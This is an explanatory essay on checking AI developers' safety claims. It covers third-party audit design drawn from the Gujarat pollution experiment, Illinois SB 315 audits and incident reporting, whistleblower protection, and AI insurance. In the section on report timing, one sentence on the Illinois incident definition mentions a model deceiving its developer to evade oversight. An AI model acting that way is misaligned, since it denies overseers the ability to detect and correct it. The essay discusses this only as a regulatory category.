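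*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to submit yearly pollution audits by auditors they hired and paid themselves. The system had safeguards on paper. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, no audit firm could visit the same factory more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its licence.

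Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors evidently took few or no measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories over two years and randomly assigned about half of them to a new system. Under this system, the researchers chose each factory's auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

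Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, an air pollutant, but the repeat measurements found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% were in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. It also reduced the factories' average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

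Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. But Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so their experiment cannot show how much each change contributed. They argue that the parts support each other. Without repeat measurements, a factory could bribe the auditor on top of paying the official fee. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with repeat measurements. And a fee that does not cover the cost of the work encourages auditors to invent figures.

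The regulator's willingness to act on bad results probably mattered too, since accurate reports might have changed little if nobody had used them. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of the factories had their water or electricity cut off at least once.

An AI audit could copy this design if it measured something definite, such as how many cancers a tool misses on 500 selected images. A second team could repeat part of the test and compare the results. A judgement about whether a company manages its risks well is harder to check this way, because two honest auditors may disagree.

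### Who audits the largest AI developers

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require yearly independent audits of companies that build the most powerful AI models. The law, SB 315, applies its main duties to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The audits begin in January 2028.

The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that the developer hires the auditor, who must have suitable expertise and be free of specified conflicts of interest. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and whether it has substantially complied with the law. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version, and give the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney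 general.

| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What happens to the auditor's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | The regulator receives it but seldom relies on it |
| Gujarat, experiment | The researchers, at random | A central fund | Independent staff repeat 20% of readings |
| Illinois | The developer | The developer | Two state authorities receive the report |

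The Illinois rules on expertise and conflicts of interest resemble the safeguards that failed in Gujarat, because an auditor who wants the contract again next year still has a reason to be lenient. Illinois does have some advantages: the rules cover only a handful of companies, the audits will attract public attention, and a large accounting firm has a reputation to protect. The state could reduce the risk further by having a second team repeat some of the auditor's tests.

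Penalties are modest for companies of this size. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), they can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can seek them. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.6% of a year's revenue.

The audit also depends on what the developer has promised. SB 315 requires each large developer to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, so a developer that promises little will find it easier to comply. *AI Makes It Hard to Hide and Harder to Stay Safe*, a September 2026 essay from United Nations University, argues that auditors should also ask whether a system's purpose remains acceptable, which is a much broader question than whether a company followed its own plan.

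OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, but the trade group TechNet objected to its audits, saying private auditors would be making highly subjective decisions without national standards. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms were able to do the work, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Both may be right, because a firm can be competent to run an audit without having an agreed standard for judging the result.

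Cooley warns that audit reports could lead regulators to a company's weaknesses or become evidence in court. It advises companies to review the role of legal privilege, which lets them keep some communications with their lawyers confidential. A developer that follows this advice may write less down, leaving auditors with less to read.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but neither requires an audit. As introduced in 2025, two other California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, dealt with auditors. SB 813 would have had the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register helps buyers avoid disreputable auditors, but it does not remove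 an auditor's incentive to please the client.

The European Union avoids that problem by letting the regulator choose the evaluator. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the evaluations are not annual, and the Commission can order one only when it lacks the information to judge whether a developer is complying, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU.

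American companies have also made voluntary promises. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators from outside organisations in the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Later that month, six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls and outside auditors but is not legally enforceable. An embedded evaluator could see far more than an annual auditor, including tests the company never publishes and models it uses only internally. But if the company can end the arrangement whenever it likes, the evaluator has the same reason to be lenient as an auditor in Gujarat.

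### Why the timing of a report matters

Some information loses much of its value before the next annual audit. In 2026, an online portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was breached in a case that involved OpenAI. The access took place in June, OpenAI knew about it in August, and the Australian government received the report on 10 September. The report therefore arrived at least 72 days after the access and between 10 and 40 days after OpenAI knew about it.

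A government that does not know about a breach cannot close the weakness or warn the people whose records are at risk. Likewise, a hospital that does not know its X-ray tool has developed a fault cannot respond to it or warn patients. Suppose the fault causes 10 units of harm a day, and the developer discovers it after 50 days but waits another 30 before telling hospitals. By then the fault has caused 800 units of harm, 300 of them while the developer knew and hospitals did not.

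| | Days until hospitals know | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 80 | 800 |
| Developer reports within three days of discovery | 53 | 530 |
| Developer discovers the fault in half the time | 55 | 550 |
| Both | 28 | 280 |

A reporting deadline shortens only the delay between discovering a problem and reporting it. In the Medicare case, at least a month passed before OpenAI knew about the problem, and better monitoring might have saved as much time as faster reporting.

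Under the Illinois law, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) explains that such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases outside controlled tests in which a model deceives its developer to evade oversight in a way that makes catastrophic harm materially more likely. Unauthorised access to a health portal might not meet either description. The reports go to authorities in Illinois, so a government elsewhere would have to rely on those authorities or the developer to warn it.

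A developer facing a tight reporting deadline may be tempted to call an incident minor, or to delay the investigation that would trigger the deadline. A regulator could reduce this temptation by accepting a brief notice within three days and a full explanation later. It could also collect reports from the organisations that use the system, since a hospital or government agency may notice the damage before the developer does.

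### What employees know

A developer's own staff may know about a problem before any auditor, customer or regulator. Suppose an engineer sees test results showing that the X-ray tool misses tumours on portable machines, and her manager decides not to tell hospitals. If reporting this gives her a 50% chance of losing a job worth 200 to her, her expected loss is 100. She may stay silent even though the report would be worth far more to patients.

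Protection against retaliation reduces what she could lose, while anonymity reduces the chance that anyone identifies her. If that chance falls to 10%, her expected loss from reporting falls to 20. Anonymity is harder to achieve when only five people saw the results, because her manager can guess who reported them.

Starting in January 2028, Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to set up anonymous internal reporting channels and prohibits retaliation, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the stronger internal reporting duties among the features that distinguish the Illinois law from California's and New York's.

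An internal channel takes the engineer's warning to the company that she thinks is hiding the problem. It can still help, because senior managers may not have known about the problem and will find it harder to claim ignorance later. But if they do nothing, patients will learn of it only if she can also safely go to a regulator. She may also be wrong, perhaps because she saw a bad early test but not the later one that corrected it, so a regulator should treat her report as a reason to ask for the full results.

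### What an insurer can find out

An insurer has a stronger reason than most auditors to discover the truth, because it loses money if it underestimates a risk. It can test the system and, before offering cover, ask the developer or hospital detailed questions. If the answers were false, it may be able to refuse a claim. It also sees claims from many customers. If a fault leads to one claim every four years at each hospital, no single hospital will notice a pattern, but an insurer with 40 such hospitals will receive about ten claims a year.

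United Nations University argues that AI is making such checks cheaper and more continuous. An insurer could, for example, monitor how often radiologists correct a tool's drafts and investigate when the rate changes. The hospital would have to agree to share the data and might worry that its premium would rise.

The insurer also faces information problems, starting with adverse selection. Suppose half of all developers are careful, with expected losses of 50 a year, and the rest are careless, with expected losses of 100. An insurer that cannot tell them apart has to charge 75 to break even. If careful developers would pay at most 70 for insurance, they leave, and the premium rises to 100. The insurer can avoid this by testing the tools before it sets a price, or by offering a cheaper policy with partial cover, which careful developers are more likely to choose.

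Moral hazard begins once the policy is in force. The developer in the earlier example can spend 30 on tests to cut its expected losses from 100 to 50. If insurance covers every loss and the premium doesn't depend on testing, the developer saves 30 by skipping the tests. An insurer that can verify the tests can charge 50 with them and 100 without them. The developer then tests, because doing so lowers its total cost from 100 to 80.

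If the insurer cannot verify the tests, the developer must keep part of the risk. With a share s of each loss left to the developer, testing is worthwhile only if

50s > 30, or s > 60%.

The insurer can therefore cover no more than 40% of the loss if it wants the developer to be careful. With an independent audit it trusts, the insurer could cover much more, so developers have a reason to pay for good audits even where the law doesn't require them.

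AI also creates a risk that insurers cannot easily spread. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance of a $1 million loss each year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will very rarely have more than 20. But if all the hospitals use the same model, and the 1% is the chance of a bad update that affects all of them, the insurer will face either no claims or 1,000 at once. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer must be able to pay $1 billion in a single year.

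Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, began offering optional general liability clauses that exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI. A hospital whose insurer adopts such a clause might not discover the gap in its cover until after an accident. Even a hospital that reads the clause learns little about its own tool, because the insurer may apply the same exclusion to good and bad systems.

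Other companies sell insurance specifically for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses caused by AI tools that perform worse than expected. Such a policy might pay out if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. Armilla assesses a model before insuring it, which reduces adverse selection and gives the customer an opinion from a company that will lose money if the opinion is too favourable.

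The hospital should still check what the insurer tested. A policy against declining performance might never pay for tumours that a tool has always missed on portable machines, because the tool has not become worse. Insurers also base premiums on the claims they expect to pay, which may be far fewer than the injuries a tool causes. If most patients with a missed tumour never learn that the tool was at fault, the developer of a dangerous tool may pay a low premium.
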